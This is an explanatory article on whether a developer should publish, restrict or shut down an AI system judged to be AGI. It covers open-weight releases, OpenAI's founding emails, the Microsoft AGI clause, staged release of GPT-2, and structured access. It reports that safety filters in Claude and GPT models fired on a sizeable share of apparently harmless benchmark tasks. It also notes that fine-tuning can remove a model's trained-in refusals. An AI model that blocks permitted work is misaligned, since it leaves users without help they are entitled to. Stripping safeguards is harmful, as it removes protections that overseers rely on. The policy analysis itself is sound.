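# Whether to open or restrict a powerful AI system once it is deemed AGI

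## Open and closed AI models and the origin of the dispute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual or economically valuable work, though definitions differ. A company that concludes it has built one must decide who can use it, and its board of directors may make that decision. The board can publish the system for anyone to download, sell access to it, admit only vetted users, keep it inside the company or switch it off. AI companies already face a smaller version of this choice with every model they finish, and they make different choices. In 2026 anyone can download some very strong models, while the strongest stay on their developers' own machines. The argument over which course is safer goes back at least to the launch of OpenAI, later the maker of ChatGPT, in December 2015 and to a few emails its founders exchanged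 three weeks later.

### What a person gets by downloading a model

A language model is a program that takes in text, and often images, and produces a reply. Its abilities depend on its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. To train the model, the developer has it predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text, and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch of predictions. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six models from a university in Abu Dhabi. The team trained the largest, which has about 375 billion weights, on 15.1 trillion tokens in this first stage of training, and the finished file takes up 758 gigabytes. When people talk about releasing, withholding or stealing a model, they mean a file like this.

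Pre-training, the first stage, uses most of the computing power, and anyone who downloads the weights gets the result for free. Changing the model afterwards takes much less computing power. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines fine-tuning as training an existing model on additional data, either to suit it to a task or to make it more useful in general. The K2 Team used 330 billion tokens for supervised fine-tuning of its largest model, about 2% of the pre-training total, and an outsider can teach a model one narrow skill with far less. Further training can improve a model substantially. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, trained its Kimi K3 model further to produce Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is the same size but scores 3.5 points higher on *JFinBench* (2026), a test that draws on Japanese financial certification exams. Anyone with the K3 weights, the chips and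 the skill could attempt something similar.

Anyone who downloads the model can also run it offline, examine its inner workings (some safety research depends on this) or adapt it to a language the developer neglected. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists all of these as benefits of openness. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, produced the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes its own models' weights, so it comes from people who have a stake in open release but take its risks seriously.

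Those risks begin with safeguards, the measures a developer takes against harmful use. The developer trains some safeguards into the model, so that it refuses certain requests. Others operate outside the model, such as input and output filters, monitoring, and checks on who holds an account. Only the trained-in refusals are part of the weights, and fine-tuning can remove them, even by accident. Tse and colleagues point to research in which common, harmless training data weakened a model's safety training.

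A model's weights do not come with a record of the text used to train it. Without that text and the training code, nobody outside the developer can repeat the original training, so people who download the weights have a working system but may have little idea how to build the next one.

### How much computing power it takes

Running a model at a useful speed normally requires holding its weights in the memory of specialised chips, so the file size largely determines what kind of machine can run it. The smallest K2-Horizon model, at 2.2 gigabytes, suits a phone, an 18-gigabyte one suits a good home computer, and the 758-gigabyte flagship needs a server with several chips. In August 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the world's best had been 6 to 12 months earlier. It added that the real gap was probably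 somewhat longer, because developers often tune small models to the tests.

Kimi K3, at the other end, has 2.8 trillion weights and takes up 1.56 terabytes as a download, as Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* on the day the model was released in July. The download is compressed to little more than half a byte per weight, compared with two bytes for the K2 Team's flagship. In its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI recommended using 64 or more accelerators, the chips that run such models. Very few people own that much hardware, but they can rent it. Hyperstack, a cloud company, ran K3 on 32 of Nvidia's H100 chips at $64 an hour, its rate for spare capacity. A month of continuous use at that price would cost about $46,000.

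Tse and colleagues infer that the very largest open models are mainly at risk of misuse by well-resourced actors, because serving and fine-tuning such models takes substantial computing power and expertise. They seem right about expertise. Judging by the rental price alone, though, a great many small firms could afford to run a model of this size, although fine-tuning it needs more memory.

People who only want to use K3 don't need chips or expertise. On release day, Willison found seven providers offering it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, most of them at Moonshot's price. The week before, Moonshot had stopped accepting new subscribers because demand had exceeded its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Once the weights were released, the supply of K3 no longer depended on how many chips Moonshot had.

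### Open-weight, open-source and closed models

Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, which means only that anyone can download the weights. People often call such models open source, but that term implies much more. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has also published a definition of open-source AI. It applies only to systems that anyone may use, study, modify and share for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. A developer who cannot share the data itself may provide a full description instead.

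K3 fails this test on its licence alone. The terms on its download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, let anyone run the model, alter it and sell copies. But a business that hosts models for others must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if its group takes in more than $20 million over twelve months. Moonshot calls K3 only "open weight", and Willison credits the company for this. K2-Horizon is close to fully open. Besides the weights, the team published 380 training snapshots, 21.6 terabytes of training data, its training logs and 17 code repositories. The models and data are under permissive licences.

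The difference between the two releases is large for a researcher but smaller for a board worried about safety, because anyone with the weights can run the system, alter it and remove its refusals, whatever else the developer publishes. The safety dispute is therefore mostly about weights, even when the people in it say "open source".

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private. Other people can use the model, if at all, only through an app or a programming interface that sends their requests to machines the developer controls. The developer can therefore refuse requests, watch for abuse, close accounts, fix a fault for every user at once, or withdraw the model.

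Moonshot ran into such controls when it compared K3 with its American rivals. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 triggered a fallback on 35% of the tasks in one set of long programming tasks, and 10% of the tasks in one of Moonshot's own coding tests set off a cybersecurity guard on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These were benchmark exercises and presumably harmless, so the figures give some idea of how much legitimate work these filters can catch. A person running K3 on rented chips meets no such filter unless they install one. A developer can open a closed model later, but it cannot recall weights that people have already copied.

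### OpenAI's founding and the emails of January 2016

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that almost definitely no one could stop humanity from developing AI, so it seemed good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory, the year before. Musk was, if anything, more worried. A few months after OpenAI was founded, he complained to a colleague about DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy". These emails became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and the company's replies to it.

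OpenAI launched on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit, with Altman and Musk as co-chairs and $1 billion in pledges. OpenAI (2015) said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world. Fortune (2015) reported that any advances would be publicly available. Three days before the launch, Altman had sent Musk a draft saying AI should "not be concentrated in the hands of the few". The final text, as it appears on OpenAI's site today, instead says "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the press release for the Future of Life Institute on launch day, and its version of the sentence ends "as is possible safely". It is hard to tell now which wording came first, but the word "safely" matters because the dispute is over whether safety should limit how widely AI is shared.

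*Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015) quotes an interview in which the journalist Steven Levy asked two of OpenAI's founders, Altman and Musk, whether OpenAI's work might surpass human intelligence. Altman expected it would, "but it will just be open source and useable by everyone". Levy then asked whether this would also empower a Dr. Evil. Musk replied that they had debated the question quite a bit, and Altman said that many AIs in many hands would probably stop the occasional bad actor.

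In November, shortly before OpenAI was founded, Altman privately told Musk about a planned bylaw. It would require the board's consent before OpenAI could release a technology that might compromise the safety of humanity.

On 2 January 2016, an acquaintance emailed Musk Alexander's essay, which opposed open-sourcing AI on safety grounds. Musk forwarded it to Altman, Greg Brockman (the chief technology officer) and Ilya Sutskever (the research director). Sutskever replied within the hour that as AI drew nearer, "it will make sense to start being less open". He wrote that the "Open" in the company's name meant that everyone should benefit from "the fruits of AI" once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy for the short and perhaps the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes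 later.

In the email, Sutskever distinguished two meanings of "open" that the launch had conflated. Openness as shared science means publishing methods and code so that other people can build the system themselves. Openness as shared benefits means that people everywhere gain from what the system does, whoever holds it, which is possible in principle even if the system is closed. Brockman drew a similar distinction in March 2016, when he drafted answers for a fact-checker at the magazine *Wired*. He allowed that it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately, but promised to give away "all the benefits of all of our research". Musk approved that wording as well.

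OpenAI (2024) published the January exchange in response to the lawsuit and concluded that Musk had understood that the mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI. The company selected the emails in its own defence, and Musk's reply of "Yup" is weak evidence of how far he had thought the matter through. But the wording is plain, and the date supports OpenAI's reading. In January 2016 OpenAI was a non-profit with no product to protect, and by its own account the founders decided to create a for-profit entity only in late 2017. A commercial motive for secrecy therefore cannot easily explain Sutskever's email, though it may explain much of what came later.

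Nobody in the exchange mentioned model weights, and neither meaning of "open" quite covers releasing them. An open-weight release gives people the finished system but may leave the science behind it unpublished. OpenAI offered nearly the reverse in 2015, when it had research to share but no system. A free chatbot shares the benefits of AI while the weights and the science stay private. In 2024, OpenAI said that one way it was advancing its mission was by offering a free version of its AI, which hundreds of millions of people used every day. A board that promises to make AGI "open" could therefore mean publishing the research, releasing the weights or offering free access, and these carry very different risks.

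OpenAI's founders shared two fears that lie behind the dispute over the word. They feared that a dangerous system would be available to everyone, including people who mean harm or are too careless to keep it under control. They also feared that a company, a government or a single person would control a powerful system. Publishing the weights eases the fear of concentrated power but heightens the fear of misuse and loss of control, while withholding them has the opposite effect. The founders worried about concentrated power within OpenAI as well as at Google. In 2017, during negotiations over who would control OpenAI, Brockman and Sutskever reminded Musk that its goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and told him that the structure he wanted would allow him to become the dictator.

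## What it means to deem a system AGI

OpenAI's founders argued about how open to be with AGI, which nobody had at the time, but they did not settle how anyone would recognise it. A board that has promised to treat AGI differently from an ordinary product needs a test for it, and the available tests give conflicting results for the same model. For nearly seven years, a great deal of money also depended on whether a system counted as AGI under a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, and the two companies repeatedly changed the test as the sums grew.

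### Three tests and one model

The usual starting point is OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Autonomous" excludes a tool that needs a person to check every step, while "most" allows for failure at some jobs. "Economically valuable work" makes paid work the standard, rather than exams and puzzles. The Charter makes no exception for physical jobs, so nursing and bricklaying count if it is read literally. OpenAI's web page *Our vision for the future of AGI* instead uses "generally smarter than humans", which requires neither autonomy nor usefulness at work.

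The Charter's definition is hard to apply, for reasons that include some listed in a Daily Star commentary, *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*. Nobody has said which humans the system must outperform. The economic value of many jobs is hard to define. And it may be impossible to measure how well the system does real work without first deploying it, which legal or ethical concerns may delay.

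*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, rates AI systems separately for generality and performance. A general system can handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. It is an "emerging" AGI if it equals or slightly outperforms an unskilled person. A "competent" AGI reaches at least the median of skilled adults on most tasks, an "expert" one the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" one the 99th, while a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. Skilled adults are those who have the skill being tested, so a model's English prose is compared with that of fluent, literate speakers. The paper rated the ChatGPT of 2023 as emerging AGI and found no competent AGI. The ratings depend on what a system can do, whether or not anyone has deployed it, so developers don't have to release a system for it to be judged.

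OpenAI and Microsoft agreed the third test in 2023 but never published it. The Information, a technology news site, reported it in December 2024 from documents that OpenAI had given investors. According to the passage quoted in Willison (2026), *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* summarises the same report as requiring the systems both to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work and to generate the money. The two versions differ on whether potential profits are enough, which a board would need to know to apply the test.

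The figure may reflect caps on early investors' profits. A federal court described Microsoft's investments in its *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Musk's lawsuit. Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019 entitled it to at most $20 billion in profits, its $2 billion in 2021 to at most $12 billion, and its $10 billion in 2023 to at most $60 billion. These caps total $92 billion, and other early investors' caps could account for the rest. The $60 billion cap also rose by 20% a year from January 2025. If the AGI test followed the caps, the first increase alone raised the profit threshold by $12 billion, regardless of any change in the technology.

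A board might apply all three tests to one of the leading models of late 2026. The model writes software and solves mathematical problems at a level few people reach, and it can work alone for hours. But it makes mistakes about simple pictures that a child would not make, is less dependable than a good employee on long, loosely specified projects, and cannot do manual work.

The model is probably not AGI by the Charter's definition, because too much paid work is physical and outperforming people at many of the tasks in an office job doesn't amount to outperforming them at the whole job. A board that wanted to call it AGI could do so by counting only work done at a computer and comparing the model with the average worker. On the DeepMind ladder, the model is clearly an emerging AGI. It may well be a competent one, depending on whether its weak spots make up a minority of cognitive tasks, and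 it performs at the virtuoso level or above in a few subjects.

The profit test takes no direct account of abilities. At the end of 2024, according to The Decoder, OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, so the answer then was no, unless "ability" covers an optimistic forecast. The same model could also pass or fail depending on how its owner distributed it. Had OpenAI given the weights away, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, it might never have earned $100 billion from them. If the test counts money actually earned, then opening a system makes it less likely to qualify as AGI. That is a strange property in a test that governs who may have the system. (Musk reached yet another verdict, arguing in court in 2024 that GPT-4, then a year old, was already AGI.)

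### The contract that made the verdict count

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, and OpenAI (2019) presented the investment as support for building AGI "with widely distributed economic benefits". OpenAI needed money for computing power but did not want to become a product business, so it planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as the preferred partner for selling them. The deal would not cover AGI itself. Fortune (2019) quoted Brockman as saying that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology, and that licensing would pay for building AGI. The arrangement limited openness from the start, though only for models that were not AGI. According to the court's order, Microsoft received an exclusive one-year licence to commercialise one model, which OpenAI could not open-source during that year.

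In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, OpenAI said that an AGI would be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". OpenAI's board would decide when this exception applied, and VentureBeat pointed out that the board had six members.

OpenAI thus had a reason to declare AGI early, since its own board would make the decision and a declaration would free the newest system from the licence. Fortune (2024) observed that everything would change to OpenAI's advantage once it reached AGI. But OpenAI also depended on Microsoft for money and computing power, and a doubtful declaration would have started a dispute with Microsoft. OpenAI could probably gain more by threatening to declare AGI than by declaring it.

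Calling a system AGI could also have served safety. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology expanded in 2021 and again in 2023. By then, calling a system AGI may have been the most reliable contractual way to keep a dangerous one from Microsoft, which would have given a cautious OpenAI board a motive to use the term loosely.

Microsoft wanted the declaration late or never, so the profit test suited it. OpenAI could no longer end the licence on a judgement about intelligence alone. It also needed systems capable of paying the early investors everything they could claim, and at that point Microsoft had much less to lose. The columnist Matt Levine had imagined such an ending in 2023, in a passage Willison quotes: the board hands the investors a cheque for their capped return, says "bye" and goes back to running OpenAI for humanity's benefit. The test made an early declaration nearly impossible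 for OpenAI. It also penalised caution, at least if only actual earnings counted, because a system that the board kept in-house for safety would earn little and so bring the end of the licence no closer.

It is unclear how much access Microsoft could still have lost by then. One source told The Information in 2024 that Microsoft would get anything OpenAI developed by 2030, AGI or not. But *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation*, a later article for the same site by Holmes, Palazzolo and Efrati, said the one risk to Microsoft's access through 2030 was that OpenAI's board might cut it off by deciding the AI could outsmart humans. The companies bargained as if the clause mattered. According to OODA Loop's summary of a press report on the talks, Altman and other OpenAI executives believed they were close to being able to declare AGI. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive,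 doubted that anyone could reach such a benchmark, and his company was pushing to remove the clause. Each side's view of the technology matched its financial interest, though all of them may have been sincere.

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced a new agreement under which OpenAI's board no longer had the final say on whether a system was AGI. OpenAI would still make the declaration, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Verification would end the companies' revenue-sharing arrangement and Microsoft's right to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise lapse in 2030 (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft's exclusive rights would also last only until AGI. But its licence to the models and products now ran through 2032 and included models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails", so a declaration of AGI would no longer exclude Microsoft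 from the technology, as it would have under the 2019 terms.

OpenAI could still gain from declaring AGI early, though the panel might now publicly refuse to confirm it. Microsoft had less reason than before to want a delay, because it had just exchanged its old claims for a stake in OpenAI of about 27%, which Fortune put at around $135 billion. As a shareholder, it would recover part of whatever OpenAI saved. A declaration would also end the computing-power thresholds that applied to any AGI Microsoft tried to build with OpenAI's intellectual property.

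Outsiders could not tell how the panel would reach its verdict, because the companies had announced neither its criteria nor its members, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless*. The article also quoted Altman, who had called AGI "not a super useful term" that August, and Nadella, who had dismissed claiming an AGI milestone as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". In a joint statement of 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said that the contractual definition had not changed. If this was still the definition The Information had reported, it now made little sense, because it referred to the maximum profits due to investors, and Microsoft now held ordinary shares, which have no profit cap.

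Two months later the companies stopped tying the payments to the verdict. Under the terms that OpenAI (2026) published on 27 April, OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage as before and up to a total cap. Microsoft stops paying a share to OpenAI and keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead, and Directions on Microsoft (2026) agreed. They are almost certainly right about the payments, but the announcement does not mention AGI, the expert panel or the research methods that Microsoft could use until a verdict or 2030, so part of the clause may survive in the contract.

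The easiest course for OpenAI now is never to declare AGI. On the published terms, OpenAI no longer gains anything from Microsoft by doing so, and a declaration would still attract regulators and remind the public of what the Charter promised.

### A declaration or a set of thresholds

Developers already restrict models without asking whether they are AGI. Several have published safety frameworks, which commit the company to precautions when a model acquires a particular dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computers. The company chooses the abilities, sets thresholds for them and tests new models against those thresholds. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for each ability it tracks. A model that reaches the lower threshold needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches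 the higher threshold also needs them during development.

GPT-5.6 Sol has a cybersecurity guard, set off by Moonshot's coding tests, that restricts a single ability. Deciding whether the whole model was AGI would not have helped anyone decide where to put that guard. Even OpenAI's 2025 agreement with Microsoft made its freedom to release open-weight models depend on "requisite capability criteria" rather than on the verdict about AGI. The companies did not publish those criteria.

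The case for thresholds rests partly on the fact that a system's danger doesn't always match its general ability. A system that was excellent at finding flaws in software but poor at nearly everything else would fail the Charter's test, yet a board might have good reasons not to publish its weights. Another system could do accounts, translation and customer service better than people while knowing no more about pathogens than models already in circulation. If enough valuable work was of that sort, the system would count as AGI but add little to the risk of misuse. In practice, danger and general ability tend to rise together, since the same training that improves a model's planning and coding also improves its hacking. An AGI verdict is therefore some evidence of danger, but a board can't tell from it which dangers the system poses or how serious they are.

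Timing is a bigger problem for the Charter's definition. If the best evidence that a system outperforms people at their jobs comes from workplaces, the board will have to decide whether to release the system before it has that evidence. A test for a specific ability can take place before release. OpenAI no longer expects AGI to arrive at a clear moment it could react to. In March 2025, in a passage The Decoder quotes, it described the first AGI as one step in a gradual progression towards more useful systems.

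Unlike thresholds, however, a declaration is public and anyone can understand it. A company that handles each model under a technical framework can pass many small thresholds without its board ever discussing whether a private firm should own such a system. In the Charter, OpenAI promised to use its influence over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all and to avoid unduly concentrating power. After a declaration, outsiders would know it was time to ask how OpenAI meant to keep these promises.

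Thresholds also cover only the dangers that somebody thought to test for, and a generally capable system may combine abilities in ways that testers did not anticipate. Some worries are about general ability itself. The owner of a system that outperforms people at most paid work has an enormous economic advantage, even if the system stays below every threshold for weapons and hacking. The Charter's definition is roughly the right one for judging that risk.

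But declaring a system AGI forces a decision only if somebody has to make the declaration, and the Microsoft contract is a discouraging example. OpenAI never declared AGI while doing so carried consequences under the contract, the companies kept their working definition private, and they eventually removed the consequences. OpenAI had meanwhile begun to avoid the term. When it introduced a five-level scale of progress in 2024, Fortune suggested that it might have left "AGI" out of the discussion because the term had become so loaded. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) found less about AGI and more about power in the principles that Altman published in April 2026. In those principles, OpenAI expects periods when it will have to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems before going further, but this broad commitment is not tied to any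 particular event.

Thresholds involve a similar conflict of interest, since the developer usually writes the tests, runs them and can revise the policy. But they are easier to check than a claim that a model outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, which nobody can establish within weeks. An outside evaluator with access to the model can find out in that time whether it can break into a given kind of system.

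Thresholds are therefore the better trigger for deciding who gets which abilities. Deciding who should control a generally capable system needs a separate trigger, which should come before AGI. The Charter offers a model. In it, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical condition. That condition depends on a forecast and would be easy to dispute. A board could choose something more measurable, such as the share of its company's work that the system does unaided, and commit to reviewing who controls the system once that share passes a figure it has published in advance.

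## The options from open release to shutdown

A board that has declared its system AGI, or seen it pass a threshold, has at least nine options, ranging from publishing everything to deleting the system. People debating the issue often group several of these together as "open" or "closed".

### Nine options

An open-weight release, such as Kimi K3's, may include only the weights, while a full open-source release also includes the code and details of the training data. In a delayed open release, the developer plans to publish the weights after a fixed period or once it has finished its tests. Until then, the system is an ordinary closed model, and the developer can still change its plans.

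A public service is a closed model that anyone who can open an account may use, subject to its safeguards. Trusted access requires users to be approved first. A company can offer both at once and give approved users more than the public gets. An in-house system is available only to the developer's own staff. They can still use it for software or research, and customers may buy the results without knowing that the system exists.

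In a transfer, the developer gives a government or an international body the weights and the power to decide who has access. Giving officials a login is only trusted access, since the developer can close the account. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on how AI could favour the defenders of computer networks, describes a scheme close to a transfer. The owner of a dangerous system, perhaps a government, would let very few people operate it. Other organisations could ask the owner to attack their networks with it and show them their weak points, so they would benefit from the system without having access to it.

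A pause stops further training, deployment or both, for a set time or until some condition is met. The developer keeps the weights and intends to resume. A shutdown ends all use of the system with no plan to resume. If the developer stores the weights, it can restart the system quickly. If it deletes them, it can retrain the system only if it has the data, code and computing power. Deletion is therefore final only if the developer also destroys the means of training and nobody else has a copy of the weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes stopping developers earlier, at a "Capability Boundary" above which they should not build or deploy a system.

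| Option | Who can use it | Who can inspect it | Who can alter it | Who profits | What the developer can monitor or withdraw | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full open-source release | Anyone with the hardware | Anyone, including code and data details | Anyone | Anyone | Nothing | No |
| Open-weight release | Anyone with the hardware, within the licence | Anyone, but perhaps only the weights | Anyone | The developer, hosts and firms that build on it | Nothing, though it can sue over the licence | No |
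| Delayed open release | Early users, later anyone | Developer, later anyone | Developer, later anyone | Developer first, later anyone | Everything until publication | Until publication |
| Public service with safeguards | Anyone with an account | Developer; others see only its replies | Developer, and customers if it offers fine-tuning | Developer and firms that build on it | Requests, accounts and the system | Yes |
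| Trusted access | Approved users | Developer and researchers it admits | Developer, and approved users if it lets them | Developer and approved users | Requests, accounts and the system, with users identified | Yes |
| In-house use | Staff | Developer and auditors it admits | Developer | Developer | Everything | Yes |
| Transfer to a public body | The new holder and whoever it admits | The new holder | The new holder | Depends on the terms | Whatever the terms allow | Only if the new holder agrees |
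| Pause | Nobody, or existing users | Developer | Nobody while training stops | Nobody, or the developer from existing services | Everything | Yes |
| Shutdown, weights stored | Nobody | Whoever keeps the weights | Nobody while it stays off | Nobody | Everything | Yes |
| Shutdown, weights deleted | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nothing is left | Only by training again |

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses the controls it has over a closed model, which is why Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, treats publication as the critical boundary. Zhang concedes that "open-weight versus closed" is a reductive distinction but keeps it because developers do face the choice of whether to publish. Download sites can still remove a published model, which stops many casual wrongdoers but not a determined one who finds a copy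 elsewhere, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

### GPT-2 and staged release

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 was the first well-known attempt at a middle course between publishing a model and withholding it. GPT-2 was a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, and OpenAI worried that people would use it for fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. The company had trained four sizes of the model, but in February it published only the smallest, which had 124 million weights. It released the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, in November.

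OpenAI's own report on the release of GPT-2, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), describes the release as staged from the start. MIT Technology Review reported in August 2019 that OpenAI had at first withheld the full model and had adopted the staged release only in May. It also reported that researchers were divided over the decision to withhold the model, which some thought a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt.

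In a staged release, a developer starts with a limited version or a small group of users and studies what happens before deciding whether to go further. During its staged release of GPT-2, OpenAI monitored public forums where people with a record of spreading disinformation might plan to use the model. Solaiman and colleagues report that OpenAI found some discussion of misuse but no actual misuse. They also report that the discussion had declined by mid-May 2019 and that the people involved showed little technical understanding.

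OpenAI also gave four research organisations early access to the larger versions. Some received the model under a legal agreement that ruled out commercial use, and some could generate text through a secure interface. A team at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing. OpenAI reported in November that the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Because the full model scored only slightly higher than the 774-million version, OpenAI was more inclined to publish it. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone.

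This is weak evidence that the staged release protected anyone. Monitoring forums mostly catches amateurs, and OpenAI admitted that it could not rule out attempts at misuse by governments or sophisticated criminals. GPT-2 may also not have been good enough to be worth misusing. By November other groups had released larger models, and OpenAI said it was completing the staged release to give the community a test case. Still, OpenAI had learned more about misuse and detection since February, and the public had waited the full nine months only for the largest version.

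A developer that runs a staged release also chooses the early users, and researchers who depend on it for access may hesitate to publish unfavorable findings. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) therefore proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose the early users. A developer could use such a board at any stage short of full publication.

The plan also depends on keeping the later stages secret until their release. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before publishing the weights. Someone leaked the weights 12 days later.

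OpenAI published no further language model weights until August 2025. Bengio and colleagues now define staged release as releasing a model to progressively larger groups, whereas OpenAI had released progressively larger models to everyone. Each stage in 2019 was irreversible because OpenAI published the weights. With the newer kind of staging, the developer can keep the model on its own machines and so can go back a stage. Anthropic took this approach in 2026, when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations and, in June, put a model of the same class on general sale as Claude Fable 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company had said that wider access would depend on whether it could build sufficient safeguards.

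### Structured access

The theory behind this newer approach comes largely from the researcher Toby Shevlane. OpenAI had offered GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, only to approved users, through a web page and a programming interface. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) treats this as an early example of a general method. Shevlane argues that a model's weights are both information that people can copy, study and pass on, and a tool that can write essays or sort messages when run on a suitable computer. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information needed to recreate it.

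Shevlane's method needs two sets of controls. Use controls determine who may use the system and for what. For example, a developer that does not want its model to diagnose illness could leave medical text out of the training data (a software control) or turn away customers who plan to offer diagnoses (a procedural control). Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting round these limits by retraining the model or building their own version. The obvious one is keeping the weights private. Another is capping the number of requests, because a user who collects enough of a model's answers can train a new model on them.

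Publishing only some of the information works badly by comparison. Microsoft researchers published their chatbot DialoGPT, whose replies were often offensive, without the final piece of code that produces text. The model was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it fully. Shevlane says there is no "sweet spot" at which people know enough for the good uses but too little for the bad ones. He also counts GPT-2 as selective disclosure, because the smaller versions were worse at everything, including harmless uses, and anyone could modify them.

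He is persuasive about software that people download. The provider of a hosted service can allow some uses and refuse others, which is not possible with a downloaded file, although the provider has to guess at users' intentions. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks the model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". The user may want to repair the code or break into a system that runs it. OpenAI decided to assess the person as well as the request. Everyone gets a model that refuses clearly malicious requests, and automated monitors check for suspicious activity. Security teams that need a more capable or permissive model can apply to an invitation-only programme. On *Request Daybreak Access*, the application page for its current scheme, OpenAI asks for extra identification and details of the applicant's work, and acknowledges that these checks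 will not prevent all misuse.

Structured access can also be much narrower than a chat service. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, DeepMind gave biologists AlphaFold 2's predictions of the structure of the virus's proteins, but did not build an interface that would let them query the model themselves. An AGI developer could similarly share a new drug or mathematical proof that its system produced while keeping the system in-house.

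### The gradient of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release, from least to most open: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, available through a programming interface, downloadable and fully open. More open releases let outsiders audit and study a system more thoroughly, but make it harder for the developer to control the risks. If a system is fully closed, people outside a small group within the company may not know it exists.

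Solaiman drew the levels from systems announced between 2018 and 2022. Language models with fewer than six billion weights were mostly near the open end, while more powerful ones, especially those from large companies, tended to be closed. She thought this might be because powerful models need more care, or because the large companies able to build them can also keep them to themselves.

The gradient improves on a choice between open and closed, but not everything on it is a matter of degree. A staged release is a schedule that moves a model along the gradient over time. Solaiman placed systems by how they were first released, so GPT-2 is listed as "staged" even though anyone can download it today. Solaiman also treats the choice between approved users and the general public as a separate one, which applies to both hosted and downloadable models. Bengio and colleagues leave staging out of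 their list of seven levels and add a level for services that let customers fine-tune a model. Neither list includes a transfer, a pause or a shutdown, so a board that relied on them would miss some of its options.

A system's position on the line is also a poor guide to how many people can use it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a model's availability from access to it, which also depends on the cost of running the model, the skill required and whether it suits the user's needs, including the language they use. The paper estimates that the chips to run Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B locally would cost at least $200,000, even in a compressed form. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closed model of similar standing, cost $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million of output, with no hardware to buy. Someone with a laptop and ten dollars could use the closed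 model but could not run a private copy of the open one. The gap narrows when other companies host an open model, as they did with Kimi K3 on the day of its release.

Solaiman and colleagues point out that a simple interface also helps malicious users with few computer skills. A board that counts only downloads could therefore underestimate the benefits and dangers of a popular closed service.

### Cases that fit badly

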